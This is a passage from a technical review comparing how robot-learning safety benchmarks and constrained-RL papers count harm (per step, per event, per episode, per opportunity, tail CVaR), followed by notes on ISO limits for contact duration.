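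Incidents occurred only when the fault sent the arm towards targets out of its reach. At the highest setting, the monitor logged 124 raw scans but two incidents, which lasted a total of 602 simulation steps, or 2.5 seconds. The same behaviour gives a count of 124, 2 or 602, depending on the unit. Joy also tried merge gaps of 1, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 steps, from about 4 to 250 milliseconds, and the number of incidents never changed.

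This is expected when violations are unbroken, because there are no breaks to merge across. It doesn't show that 15 steps is a good choice for an arm that bounces or rattles.

Joy's result is also limited evidence. Each planner had five runs per fault setting, but the repeats add little because the final placement error in the out-of-reach runs was identical within each setting. The paper describes the incidents both as the robot reaching outside its workspace and as contact violations, so it is unclear whether the arm hit anything. The monitor is also supposed to check every step, yet 602 steps of unbroken violation produced only 124 scans, about one for every five steps.

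### Which episodes and contacts enter the count

With sliding enabled, 38.5–56.8% of successes in VLN-SAFE were "dirty successes" (with at least one collision step), depending on the policy. But successful episodes contained only 1.2–42.1% of all collision steps. A safety measure computed only on successes can therefore miss nearly all collision steps, a larger gap than Fan and colleagues found for violations in SafeVLA-Bench.

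The guard's effect on dirty successes shows another problem with this measure. The published success rates imply that, with sliding disabled, the guard changed the share of successes that were dirty as follows:

| Policy | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMA | 23% | 49% |
| StreamVLN | 18% | 41% |
| OmniNav | 48% | 56% |
| ETPNav | 32% | 27% |
| ETP-R1 | 42% | 32% |

For three of the five policies, the share of successes that included contact rose even though collision steps fell by at least 62%. The guard freed robots that would otherwise have stayed stuck, and many of them went on to reach the goal. These episodes had already included contact, so they moved from "failed with contact" to "succeeded with contact" without becoming more dangerous. As a share of all episodes, contact-free successes rose for every policy, from 9.3% to 12.7% for CMA and by more for the others.

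Switching off sliding has a similar effect in the other direction. CMA's collision steps rose from 8.0% to 62.4% of its actions, but the share of its successes that were dirty fell from 40.9% to 23.3%. Contact that the robot could have slid past now stops it, so many dirty successes become failures and are no longer included in that share. Across the six policies, 44–91% of the dirty successes with sliding became failures without it, compared with 11–42% of the clean successes. Only three of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed state whether sliding was on.

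Both of these comparisons change the robot's motion as well as the count. Pham and colleagues also compared two rules for detecting contact on identical movements. Some navigation software assumes a collision when a forward command moves the robot less than 0.1 mm, instead of reading the simulator's collision mark. With sliding enabled, a robot usually keeps moving when it hits something, so this rule classified 77.7–87.6% of the episodes with marked collisions as clean. ETP-R1's dirty-success rate was 41.7% with the simulator's mark and 6.4% with the movement rule.

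The movement rule is still useful for finding robots that are stuck. But counts from the same log differed sixfold, so a label such as "dirty successes" is of little use without the rule for detecting contact.

### Dividing by opportunities

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides violations by the number of situations in which a robot arm could have broken a safety rule, to avoid rewarding robots that freeze. Each rule has a trigger. For example, when the arm's grasp on an object ends, the object must come to rest within five seconds. Each time a grasp ends counts as a triggered event, whether or not the object settles.

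Monitoring software converts each control step into yes-or-no statements, such as "the gripper holds the cup" or "the cup is at rest", and tracks each rule through the episode. If the robot breaks a rule, the monitor records a violation and counts unsafe steps until a recovery condition holds. It then resets and can record another violation of the same rule. For forbidden contact, the recovery condition is that the contact ends, so two separate long contacts count as two violations.

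This gives two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{violations}}{\text{triggered events}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{unsafe steps}}{\text{triggered events}}$$

The first measures how often the robot mishandles a risky situation, and the second also reflects how long the violations last. Restarting the monitor matters for both. In the RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks, episodes in which the robot broke the contact rule had an average of 3.1 to 4.5 violations, depending on the policy. An episode flag would count those as one. For most other types of hazard, the average was exactly one violation, so a flag would give the same count.

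#### Where the rankings agree and differ

Huang and colleagues ranked five policies on RoboCasa365 and seven on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, once by a violation rate that doesn't count repeated opportunities and once by violations per triggered event. Both denominators gave the same safety ranking on each benchmark.

The measures ranked types of hazard differently. In the kitchen tasks, robots triggered the contact rule 8.3 to 18.8 times per episode, but the rule about releasing objects only 1.5 to 2.2 times. A hazard that comes up often can therefore account for many unsafe episodes even if the robot handles each instance fairly well. The ratio is more useful for deciding which skill to improve, and the total for estimating how many things will get broken.

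The measures also changed differently as tasks got longer. The share of episodes with a violation rose from 12% for single-skill kitchen tasks to 60% for the longest ones. Unsafe steps per triggered event fell with task length, but the share of time spent in violation did not. Longer tasks contain more triggers, which increases the denominator of the per-event measure. This is a reason to report both of these measures, as the paper does.

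#### Needless opportunities

Dividing by opportunities is useful because it separates careful robots from inactive ones. Huang and colleagues also report coverage, which compares the rules a robot triggers with those triggered in human demonstrations of the task. A robot that stalls has low coverage, so readers can tell that its low number of violations is little evidence that it is careful.

The data give this approach some support. Failed episodes had between 1.7 and about 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones, so failing robots did more harm than their extra activity alone can explain.

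A policy can lower its violation rate by creating more of the risky situations over which violations are counted. Suppose one robot arm grasps a glass 10 times and drops it once, while another makes 40 grasps, most of them needed only because it grasps poorly, and drops the glass twice. The second arm has half the violation rate per grasp but does twice the harm.

Something similar happens in the benchmark, although it doesn't reverse the rankings. At the same level of task complexity, failed episodes triggered more events than successful ones but covered fewer different rules. The extra events came from retries, repeated grasps and incidental contacts. Across policies, triggered events per episode correlated with success at −0.97. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that triggered events measure useless activity in weaker policies, and argue that the count is therefore a suitable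 denominator. This seems at least as good an argument against using the count, since useless activity shouldn't lower a robot's violation rate.

A training comparison in the same paper makes the problem concrete. The team tested three versions of the model GR00T N1.5, each trained on different data, on the same 50 tasks with 50 episodes per task. From the least to the most capable version:

- The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%.
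- Violations fell by 26%.
- Triggered events also fell by 26%.
- Violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 for all three versions, with overlapping uncertainty intervals.

The most capable version caused about a quarter fewer violations in the same number of attempts, though it is no safer by the ratio. Because it also succeeded three times as often, it had about a quarter as many violations per completed task (0.74 divided by 3.07). Part of the improvement came from adding demonstrations of the target tasks, which halved the opportunities for collisions. If a robot learns not to reach near the glasses, the owner benefits, but the ratio does not measure that benefit.

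Huang and colleagues are right that the robot did not get better at handling each risky situation, but this means it did not get safer only if those situations were necessary. It makes sense to divide harm by the number of risky situations that the task requires, such as placing a cup on a shelf. Those that the robot creates, such as bumping into the shelf on the way, should be counted as harm, or at least counted separately.

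On RoboCasa365, more successful policies also tended to have more violations, and dividing violations by triggered events raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.66. The paper concludes that the trend reflects how reliably policies handle each opportunity, not only how many they have. With five policies, however, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, and on LIBERO the correlation without this division was strongly negative.

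#### Short impacts

The contact rule excludes any forbidden contact of up to 20 control steps (one second at 20 Hz). Huang and colleagues chose this tolerance because it was the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured, so the rule excludes about nine in ten contacts. A typical force violation in SafeVLA-Bench lasted 50 milliseconds on LIBERO and would not count under this rule, whatever its force, because the rule has no force threshold.

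The paper's explanation of failed episodes suggests that incidental contacts count as triggered events. If so, a quick knock makes a robot look safer, because it adds one event to the denominator and no violations to the numerator.

A reviewer examined 100 cases from human demonstrations and agreed with the monitor every time. The monitor had flagged 81 of them as violations, so the check is good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms. The other 19 cases are too few to give a good estimate of how many harmful impacts the monitor misses, so the check doesn't settle whether the tolerance is too generous.

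### Probabilities and force thresholds per step

The unit problem also affects the probability of a fault. One of the faults in Joy's experiment makes a gripped block slip while the arm lifts it. Drawing at random on every simulation step made a slip certain, whatever probability the experimenter had set. With a probability $p$ on each of $n$ draws, the chance of at least one slip is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

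The lowest setting was meant to give a 27% chance of slipping, but at 240 draws a second, the chance passes 99.9% within a tenth of a second. Joy fixed this by drawing once per lift. The block then slipped in 2 of 5 lifts at the low setting, 3 of 5 at the medium and 4 of 5 at the high. Slipping was no longer almost certain, but five lifts per setting are too few to confirm the intended probabilities of 27%, 52.5% and 86.5%.

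One could also keep the draw at every step but lower its probability. For a one-second lift, a total chance of 27% requires about 0.13% per step. The experimenter would have to recalculate that figure whenever the step length or the lift's duration changes.

Force thresholds have a similar dependence on time. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, train a robot to predict the outcome of each action chunk and retreat if it looks dangerous. To label dangerous contacts they use impulse, which is force multiplied by the time for which it acts. They have two thresholds:

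- A contact counts if its impulse exceeds 0.005 newton-seconds within a single simulation step of 4 ms.
- A contact counts if its impulse, summed over the whole contact, reaches 1 newton-second.

The second number is 200 times the first, but it isn't 200 times as strict. For a contact with constant force, the force needed to reach each threshold is:

| Contact duration | Threshold within one step | Threshold over the whole contact |
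| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 ms | 1.25 N | 250 N |
| 0.1 s | 1.25 N | 10 N |
| 0.8 s | 1.25 N | 1.25 N |
| 2 s | 1.25 N | 0.5 N |

Shan and colleagues use the second row as their example, where the forces differ by a factor of 8. The other rows follow from the same arithmetic and show that the order of the two forces reverses after 0.8 seconds. An arm that leans on a glass with 1 N for two seconds passes the single-step test but fails the whole-contact test, although the paper describes the whole-contact threshold as the coarser one. This matters little for the paper's own questions, in which the robot's planned motion lasts about a second, but it would matter for a robot like policy A, which leans for four seconds at a time.

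The average force needed to reach the single-step threshold also depends on the length of the simulation step. In a simulator with 2 ms steps, 0.005 newton-seconds corresponds to an average force of 2.5 N. Stating the threshold as a force would avoid this, though a longer step could still average out a very short impact.

Shan and colleagues use the low threshold for training data, so that the robot learns where contact begins and leans towards caution. They use the high one for a benchmark of 300 questions, to keep only events that are clear in the recordings. Their headline result, a fall in dangerous trials from 27.0% to 10.8%, uses the low threshold, so a touch of little more than 1.25 N, roughly the weight of a lemon, can make a trial count as dangerous. Grazing contacts were the main source of disagreement between the automatic labels and the people who checked them.

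SafeVLA-Bench sets its force limit at 200 N, while Joy uses 3,000 N because ordinary grasps in the simulator already produced forces of 2,000 to 2,600 N. A "contact violation" can therefore mean anything from a light touch to a force that would crush most household objects, whether a study counts steps, events or episodes.

None of these studies measures damage. Shan and colleagues come closest, because they count dropped and toppled objects as well as contacts, but they label a 3 cm drop the same way for a sponge as for a wine glass. Their data still show that counting only contacts would miss falling objects. In 400 trials without any safety check, 52 had a dangerous contact and 56 had an object that fell or lost its support. A collision check with access to the simulator's exact geometry reduced the contact trials to 11 but left 49 with falling objects. Their own system reduced the trials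 with falling objects to 25.

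## Training experiments with cost budgets

SafeVLA, by Zhang and colleagues, was one of the first experiments to train a VLA under a cost budget. The team took SPOC, a policy that had learned household tasks by imitation, and trained it further with a Lagrange multiplier. They did this in Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated homes where a one-armed wheeled robot must find an object, pick one up, or do both.

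### A total that mixes steps and events

Safety-CHORES has five kinds of violation. Colliding in a tight corner and touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove, each add 1 to the cost at every step on which they happen. The other three kinds are sequences: hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees (a "blind spot"), disturbing fragile objects near the target, and making a precariously placed object fall. A sequence adds 1 at its last step, however long it lasts.

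The training algorithm adds up all five and applies a single multiplier to the total, although the paper's formal problem allows a separate limit for each. A robot that rams a corner for ten steps therefore has a cost of 10, while one that sweeps glasses off a shelf for ten steps has a cost of 1. It is also unclear where a sequence ends. The published pseudocode for blind spots checks each collision separately and returns "unsafe" every time, so ten pushes against the same unseen chair could have a cost of 1 or 10, depending on how the software groups them.

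A step has no fixed duration here. At each step, the robot chooses one of 20 discrete actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning by 6° or 30°, or moving the arm by 2 or 10 cm. An episode can last up to 600 steps.

Zhang and colleagues break the cost down by type of violation, for their own policy and for FLaRe, which starts from the same SPOC policy but trains only for task success. Grouped by unit, the average costs per episode are:

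| | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations counted per step | 7.81 | 0.60 | 92% |
| Violations counted per sequence | 4.20 | 1.17 | 72% |
| Total | 12.01 | 1.77 | 85% |

About two thirds of FLaRe's cost comes from violations counted per step, compared with one third of SafeVLA's, so a unit of cost represents a different mix of harm in each column.

There are several possible reasons why per-step violations fell more. Avoiding long collisions in corners could reduce the count most, and with a per-step cost the algorithm gets exact information about which actions were bad. Corners may also be easier to avoid than obstacles the robot can't currently see. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues list better ways of identifying the responsible actions in a sequence as future work.

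A combined budget also allows one kind of harm to increase while the total falls. The cost of touching dangerous equipment was 0.065 per episode for SafeVLA and 0.020 for FLaRe. If the breakdown covers the usual 200 test episodes, that is 13 steps for SafeVLA and 4 for FLaRe, so a single bad episode could account for the difference. Still, a separate limit for dangerous equipment seems sensible in a real kitchen.

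### A budget set relative to a baseline

Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached at the end of its training. For object navigation, FLaRe's cost was 11.6, so the budget was 2.32. The average cost usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps and stayed there. In the final tests, the costs per episode were:

| Task | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Reduction |
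| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object navigation | 12.356 | 1.854 | 85.0% |
| Picking up | 7.076 | 0.372 | 94.7% |
| Fetching | 43.364 | 8.084 | 81.4% |

SafeVLA also had slightly higher success rates on all three tasks, so it didn't get these reductions by giving up on the work.

The paper's headline figure is an average reduction of 83.58%. This comes from adding up the costs of the three tasks before comparing them:

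$$1 - \frac{1.854 + 0.372 + 8.084}{12.356 + 7.076 + 43.364} = 83.58\%$$

Fetching supplies 69% of FLaRe's total cost, so it dominates the pooled figure. That figure makes sense for a robot that does each task equally often, provided that a unit of cost means the same thing in all three. The mean of the three separate reductions, 87.0%, doesn't require cost units to be comparable across tasks.

It is also unclear whether the fetching policy met its cost budget. The headline cost is 8.084, but the paper's robustness tests list 8.984 for the same policy under the same conditions. A budget of 20% of 43.364 would be 8.67, which only the lower figure meets.

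In a separate test on object navigation, the team set the budget $d$ to 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost, or about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8. Stricter budgets led to lower costs, which is reassuring, but all three use the same mixed unit. The 10% budget may have slightly reduced success. The team plots these results without listing the values.

A fixed penalty had less predictable effects. The team trained a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward. On fetching, its safety cost fell from 43.4 to 18.2, but so did its success rate, from 60.5% to 45%. On picking up, the cost rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.5. These results support Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties.

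#### What the percentage does and doesn't fix

Setting the budget as a percentage of a baseline's cost removes one of the problems with control frequency. If running the controller faster produces five times as many contact steps for the same motion, the baseline's cost and the budget both rise fivefold, so the constraint is just as strict.

Even when a budget is set as a percentage of the baseline, it matters whether harm is counted in steps or events. Suppose the baseline behaves like policy A, which leans on the glass for 40 steps in 10% of episodes. It averages 4 contact steps and 0.10 events per episode, so a 20% budget allows 0.8 steps or 0.02 events. A new policy could touch the glass just as often but pull away after 8 steps. It would average 0.8 steps, which meets the step budget, but its 0.10 events would be five times the event budget.

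The 20% rule also sets a looser budget for tasks where the baseline's cost was higher. Fetching gets about six times the budget of picking up because FLaRe's cost was about six times as high there, whether or not fetching justifies more harm. Judging whether 2.32 is acceptable in a home still requires knowing what it consists of.

A policy that meets the budget in training can still exceed it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials of the simulated homes, first separately and then together. The cost of object navigation rose to between 2.49 and 3.21, above the training budget of 2.32 but still far below FLaRe's cost in the original homes.

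### Repeated collisions in failed episodes

Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. In these tests, FLaRe averaged a cost of 71.68 per episode, SPOC 14.63 and SafeVLA 2.20. The team attributes the high costs to risky behaviour such as repeated collisions. In one of the team's example logs, a robot told to find a bed chooses "move ahead" into the same door on consecutive steps.

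The gap could be much smaller than 33-fold if collisions were counted by event. In the navigation benchmark by Pham and colleagues, one policy's 300 collision steps occurred in fewer than four events. FLaRe's 71.68 could come from a few long collisions or dozens of short ones, and Zhang and colleagues don't report which.

Part of SafeVLA's advantage here comes from stopping. The paper describes the policy as exploring cautiously for a while, then often ceasing most movement if it finds no way to carry out the instruction. This reduces harm, and it is what an owner would want when the task is impossible. But it doesn't show that the robot moves more safely, and the paper reports no distances or counts of active steps that would separate the effect of safer movement from that of less movement.

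The team also argues that safety became largely independent of success. For FLaRe, the correlation between cost and success was −0.39, so failed episodes tended to have higher costs. For SafeVLA, it was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.014. The team treats this as no correlation because it had chosen a 1% significance threshold, but describing the correlation as weaker seems fairer.

### The worst tenth of episodes

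Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, to measure how much harm an average budget can hide. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, sorted the total costs from lowest to highest, and averaged the ten highest:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

In their example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100. They call a policy "tail-safe" if its CVaR is within the budget.

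CVaR has the same unit as the cost, so it doesn't settle what to count. For the three policies that reach past the glass, the averages over the worst ten of 100 episodes are:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control steps in contact | 40 | **2** | 30 |
| Collision events | **1** | 2 | 15 |
| Episode flag | 1 | 1 | **0.5** |

Under CVaR, policy B is best by steps, A by events and C by flags, as with ordinary averages. CVaR makes policy A's long leans much more visible, because its count rises from 4 contact steps per episode to 40.

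#### Five algorithms with a budget of 25

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym that keeps its episodes of 1,000 steps and the budget of 25. In navigation, each step's cost is the number of kinds of violation occurring at that moment. The results on PointGoal1, where a simple robot has to reach goals among hazards, were:

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR ÷ budget |
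| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |

On two harder tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 9.8 and 18.2 times the budget. The 18.2 figure comes from a single training run that earned no reward.

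Only CPO kept its mean cost within the budget here, and it barely did the task. The other four algorithms had mean costs roughly twice the budget. So the table is as much evidence that these algorithms fail to enforce a limit on mean cost as that such a limit is the wrong one. SAC-Lagrangian gives a clearer example of a low mean hiding a high-cost tail in PointPush1, where a robot pushes a box. Its mean cost was 8 and its CVaR was 76, though it also earned almost no reward.

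In the navigation episodes with the highest total cost, the robot accumulated cost over long stretches, but the step totals don't show whether it stayed inside a hazard once for a long time or entered briefly many times.

### Tighter constraints and budgets carried in the state

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget. They tested four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks:

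- **Feasibility gating.** The algorithm learns to predict the worst violation still to come. It pursues reward where it predicts no violation and safety everywhere else.
- **A budget in the state.** The policy receives the unspent share of its budget as an input.
- **A multiplier that follows the tail.** The penalty rises with the costliest recent episodes. With CVaR computed over the last ten episodes, this means the single worst one.
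- **A prediction of tail cost for each action.** The algorithm estimates a range of possible future costs and penalises the upper end.

The unspent budget follows a method called Sauté RL. It starts at $z_0 = 1$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}$$

With $d = 25$, each unit of cost uses 4% of the budget. There is no discounting, so the balance can't grow during steps that incur no cost, whereas it does in the update by Lin and colleagues. Once $z_t$ is negative, the algorithm replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty at every step.

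This turns an average limit into a limit on each episode, which suits a designer worried about rare episodes with very high costs. But costs are never negative, so an episode that exceeds its budget stays over it. Every remaining step then brings the same penalty whether or not the robot causes more harm, so the penalty no longer discourages harm. An episode flag has the same problem, but with a threshold of one violation instead of 25. A penalty that grew with the excess would fix this.

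None of the four approaches worked. The team reports standardised test results for 17 policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without any constraint, and none was tail-safe. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On the second task, PointButton1, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Each configuration was trained only once, but they all failed in the same way.

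#### Success in locomotion

The same researchers had much better results with simulated walking and running robots. In these tasks, the budget limits the number of steps on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a CVaR of 597. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted for the study, reduced both to zero, while the return fell from 3,255 to 2,868. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

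In single training runs, SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe when the team lowered its average budget to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, so a special algorithm wasn't necessary. The lower budget roughly halved the return on HalfCheetah. Lowering the budget also made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on Hopper, but not on HalfCheetah.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode they examined, but only 7% of its PointButton1 episodes were both safe and high-return. They acknowledge that the tasks with a controllable tail were all locomotion tasks and those without one were all navigation tasks, so robot type, cost type and outcome vary together.

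The navigation result seems more relevant than the locomotion result to an arm near a glass, because the locomotion costs don't involve contact. A robot that is running too fast can also end the violation by slowing down, but there may be no such simple remedy for a robot that has to pass through a crowded space.

#### Few bad episodes, but very bad ones

The share of episodes within budget can be higher even when the CVaR is also higher. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within budget and the CVaR was 41. With two hazards, 94% were within budget and the CVaR was 116.

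The second policy therefore broke the limit less often but far more severely. Its ten highest-cost episodes had a combined cost of 1,162. Four of them stayed within budget and contributed at most 100 in total, so the other six averaged at least 177. The policy caused this harm while earning a slightly negative return.

### Training on one unit and reporting another

*SafeDojo* sets its budget of 0.2 on the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps, a cost that none of its results tables report. If the predictions were certain and correct, an episode with $N$ contact steps would cost

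$$\frac{\min(N,\,16)}{16}$$

This is a step count with a cap. A contact of three steps has a cost of 0.19, while contacts of 16 and 100 steps both have a cost of 1. The robot has a reason to pull away until the cost reaches the cap, after which further contact adds nothing to it.

With the cap, policies A, B and C would have average costs of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05, so all three would meet the budget and C would replace B as the best. Real predictions are less certain, so the cost also counts near misses. Sixteen steps that each carry a 20% risk of contact have a cost of 0.2, about the same as three steps of certain contact.

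In the tests, *SafeDojo* was compared with a version of SafeVLA trained from the same starting policy. Both learned with obstacles close to the target object (Level I) and then also faced obstacles placed elsewhere along the arm's path (Level II). Averaged over 16 tasks per level, the published results are:

| | SafeVLA, Level I | *SafeDojo*, Level I | SafeVLA, Level II | *SafeDojo*, Level II |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
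| Contact steps per episode | 16.1 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Episodes with contact | 28.8% | 27.3% | 24.1% | 26.3% |
| Success without contact | 45.0% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |

On Level II, *SafeDojo* has fewer contact steps but more episodes with contact. The percentages imply 50 episodes per task, so the episode counts are 210 and 193 out of 800, a difference that could easily be chance. On Level I, the two policies touch something in almost the same share of episodes, but *SafeDojo* has a third fewer contact steps. Counting only episodes with contact would have missed most of that improvement.

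For one Level I task, the paper reports that the selected policy had a predicted training cost of 0.101, about half the budget. As it notes, this doesn't prove that the policy meets a limit on actual contact. The budget alone didn't determine the outcome, since the safe success rate on that task was 58% when the multiplier started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training had only 20 to 100 policy updates, perhaps too few to correct a bad starting value.

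#### Step costs from an episode label

Detailed safety labels are expensive, so Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, start from a single label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. This is the episode flag. Their system turns it into a safety estimate for every camera frame:

1. An existing vision-language model rates each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.
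2. The software combines the ratings into one severity score, using weights chosen by hand.
3. It copies the episode's label onto all of its frames and fits a curve that converts the score into a safety margin, positive for safe and negative for unsafe.

The training algorithm then uses these margins to learn which states still allow a safe continuation. It optimizes for reward in those states and for safety in the others.

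Copying the label to every frame introduces a lot of noise. If the robot touches an obstacle once in 100 steps, the software treats all 100 frames as unsafe when it fits the curve. Any information about timing or severity has to come from the model's output for the images.

The scores only weakly distinguished safe from unsafe frames before contact. When the team tested them on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the best version reached 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trained policies still had lower costs than SafeVLA in all five test environments, so even a noisy signal of this kind may be useful for training.

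#### Five environments, several units

The cost budgets in *ShieldVLA* look similar but permit different amounts of harm:

| Environment | Budget | One unit of cost | Step length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dubins-VL (simple car) | 3.0 | A step too close to an obstacle | 0.01 s |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 3.0 | A step inside an obstacle's area | 0.1 s |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 2.32 | SafeVLA's mixture of steps and sequences | None |
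| Safety-CHORES fetching | 8.67 | SafeVLA's mixture of steps and sequences | None |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 2.0 | Unclear | 0.02 s |

If the car's policy acts at every simulation update, a budget of 3 allows it 0.03 seconds of violation, compared with 0.3 seconds for the TurtleBot. The TurtleBot also trains in episodes of up to 100 steps, but its final test uses episodes of up to 400. Its test cost of 6.90 is above the budget of 3, but because the test episodes can be four times as long, this doesn't show whether it broke the limit it trained with.

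The robot arm's cost is harder to interpret. Its episodes end when the arm touches the obstacle, so a 0-or-1 contact cost couldn't exceed 1 per episode, but the published average costs are 45.0 without safety training and 3.50 with it. Either the cost measures something other than contact, or the test episodes continue after a collision.

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA. Averaging the five separate reductions calculated from their main table gives 47%, and adding up the costs first gives 55%. The second calculation adds hundredths of a second to tenths of a second, so the first is the better summary.

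#### A safety term too small to matter

Mixing units can also make part of a constraint irrelevant. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated vehicles with a budget of 25 and added a warning signal from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. One such description was of a racing car about to crash. The multiplier then responded to

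$$(\bar{C} - d) + 0.01\,(\bar{v} - 0.5)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average episode cost and $\bar{v}$ is the average warning score, between 0 and 1. The first bracket counts cost per episode and had a typical size of 15. The second term can never exceed 0.005. At the average score of 0.624, it tightened the budget of 25 by about 0.001.

Replaying the recorded updates without the term barely changed the multiplier. With this weighting, even a perfect crash detector would have made no more difference. Averaging the scores over thousands of steps also discards the timing that a warning depends on.

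### Lower cost from doing less

The driving experiments also show how inactivity can look like safety. Tetteh and Fleming report two shares of episodes: those with a cost above the budget of 25, and "catastrophes" with a cost above 100. In the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, their method reduced catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4% and episodes over budget from 39.2% to 26.0%. (It also gave the vehicle a small reward for images that matched descriptions of good driving, which is probably what changed the behaviour, since the warning term did so little.)

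However, 28.6% of the new policies' episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. That increase of 23 percentage points is larger than the fall in either measure of harm. Some vehicles may have avoided crashes by hardly driving. The researchers raise this possibility, and based on their data, it could explain the whole improvement. In the easiest setting, catastrophes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

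A simulated racing track gave a more extreme result. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed even the first of seven stages. Average cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.98 across six groups of policies. Two of the groups account for much of that correlation, but a low cost on this track mostly meant that the car hadn't gone far.

Robot arms can also avoid collisions while failing to complete their tasks. *SafeDojo* includes a comparison with AEGIS, the safety layer from *VLSA*, which changes a policy's actions as it runs. On Level I, AEGIS had the highest share of episodes without a collision, 81.5%, but completed only 32% of tasks. In one task, placing a mug and a pudding, it avoided every collision but never succeeded, and it used the full 500 steps in every episode. Its rate of success without contact was 28.5%, compared with 39.0% for the same policy without the safety layer.

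Success without contact is useful for detecting inactivity, because a motionless arm scores zero. But it can't replace the cost, because every unsafe or failed episode gets the same score. *SafeDojo* reports both measures and the number of steps per episode, which makes cases like AEGIS easy to spot.

### One policy trained under two units

None of these experiments trains the same policy twice with only the unit of cost changed. The four stricter constraints in the tail study come fairly close, since feasibility gating predicts whether any violation lies ahead, which resembles a flag, while a budget in the state counts steps. But the four also use different learning algorithms, and all four failed, so they don't show which unit works better.

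Tayal and Nambi ran a more controlled comparison. They kept their algorithm fixed and replaced the graded safety margin with a signal that has only two values, +1 when the robot is safe and −5 when it collides. The published cost is in the same unit for both versions:

| Environment | Success, graded | Success, two-valued | Cost, graded | Cost, two-valued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 54% | 31% | 6.90 | 2.80 |
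| Safety-CHORES navigation | 68% | 65% | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 49% | 60% | 5.50 | 7.14 |
| Franka-Reach | 45% | 25% | 3.50 | 1.20 |

Success here means reaching the goal without any violation. With the two-valued signal, the TurtleBot and the robot arm had much lower costs but succeeded much less often. Tayal and Nambi say the algorithm becomes too cautious because it gets no warning before a collision. On the fetching task, the two-valued signal gave higher success and higher cost, which doesn't fit their description of a general collapse in performance.

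The form of the cost signal affects what a robot learns, even with the same algorithm and budget. But both signals apply at every step, so the comparison only tests how finely to grade danger. It does not show whether a budget on collision events leads a robot to lean on things for a long time, or whether a budget on a per-episode flag makes it careless after the first contact.

Testing that would require training the same starting policy separately with a step cost, an event cost and a flag cost. Each budget could be 20% of the starting policy's count in that unit, and each version would need the extra state information described earlier. If the experimenters logged contact at every physics update, they could score all the trained policies by steps, events, flags and seconds.

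## Duration and exposure in safety engineering

Scoring the same policies by steps, events, episode flags and seconds of contact would not show which score best reflects physical harm. Engineers who certify industrial robots face a similar question whenever a robot may touch a person, and their force limits depend on how long the contact lasts.

### Brief contact and clamping

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot bumps a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it traps the body part and keeps pressing. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, put the boundary at 0.5 seconds and give force and pressure limits for transient contact that are at least twice those for quasi-static contact.

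The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 (*Robotics*) absorbed most of the specification. Its Annex M gives non-binding guidance on the limits for both kinds of contact. Zanella and colleagues report that the method carried over unchanged.

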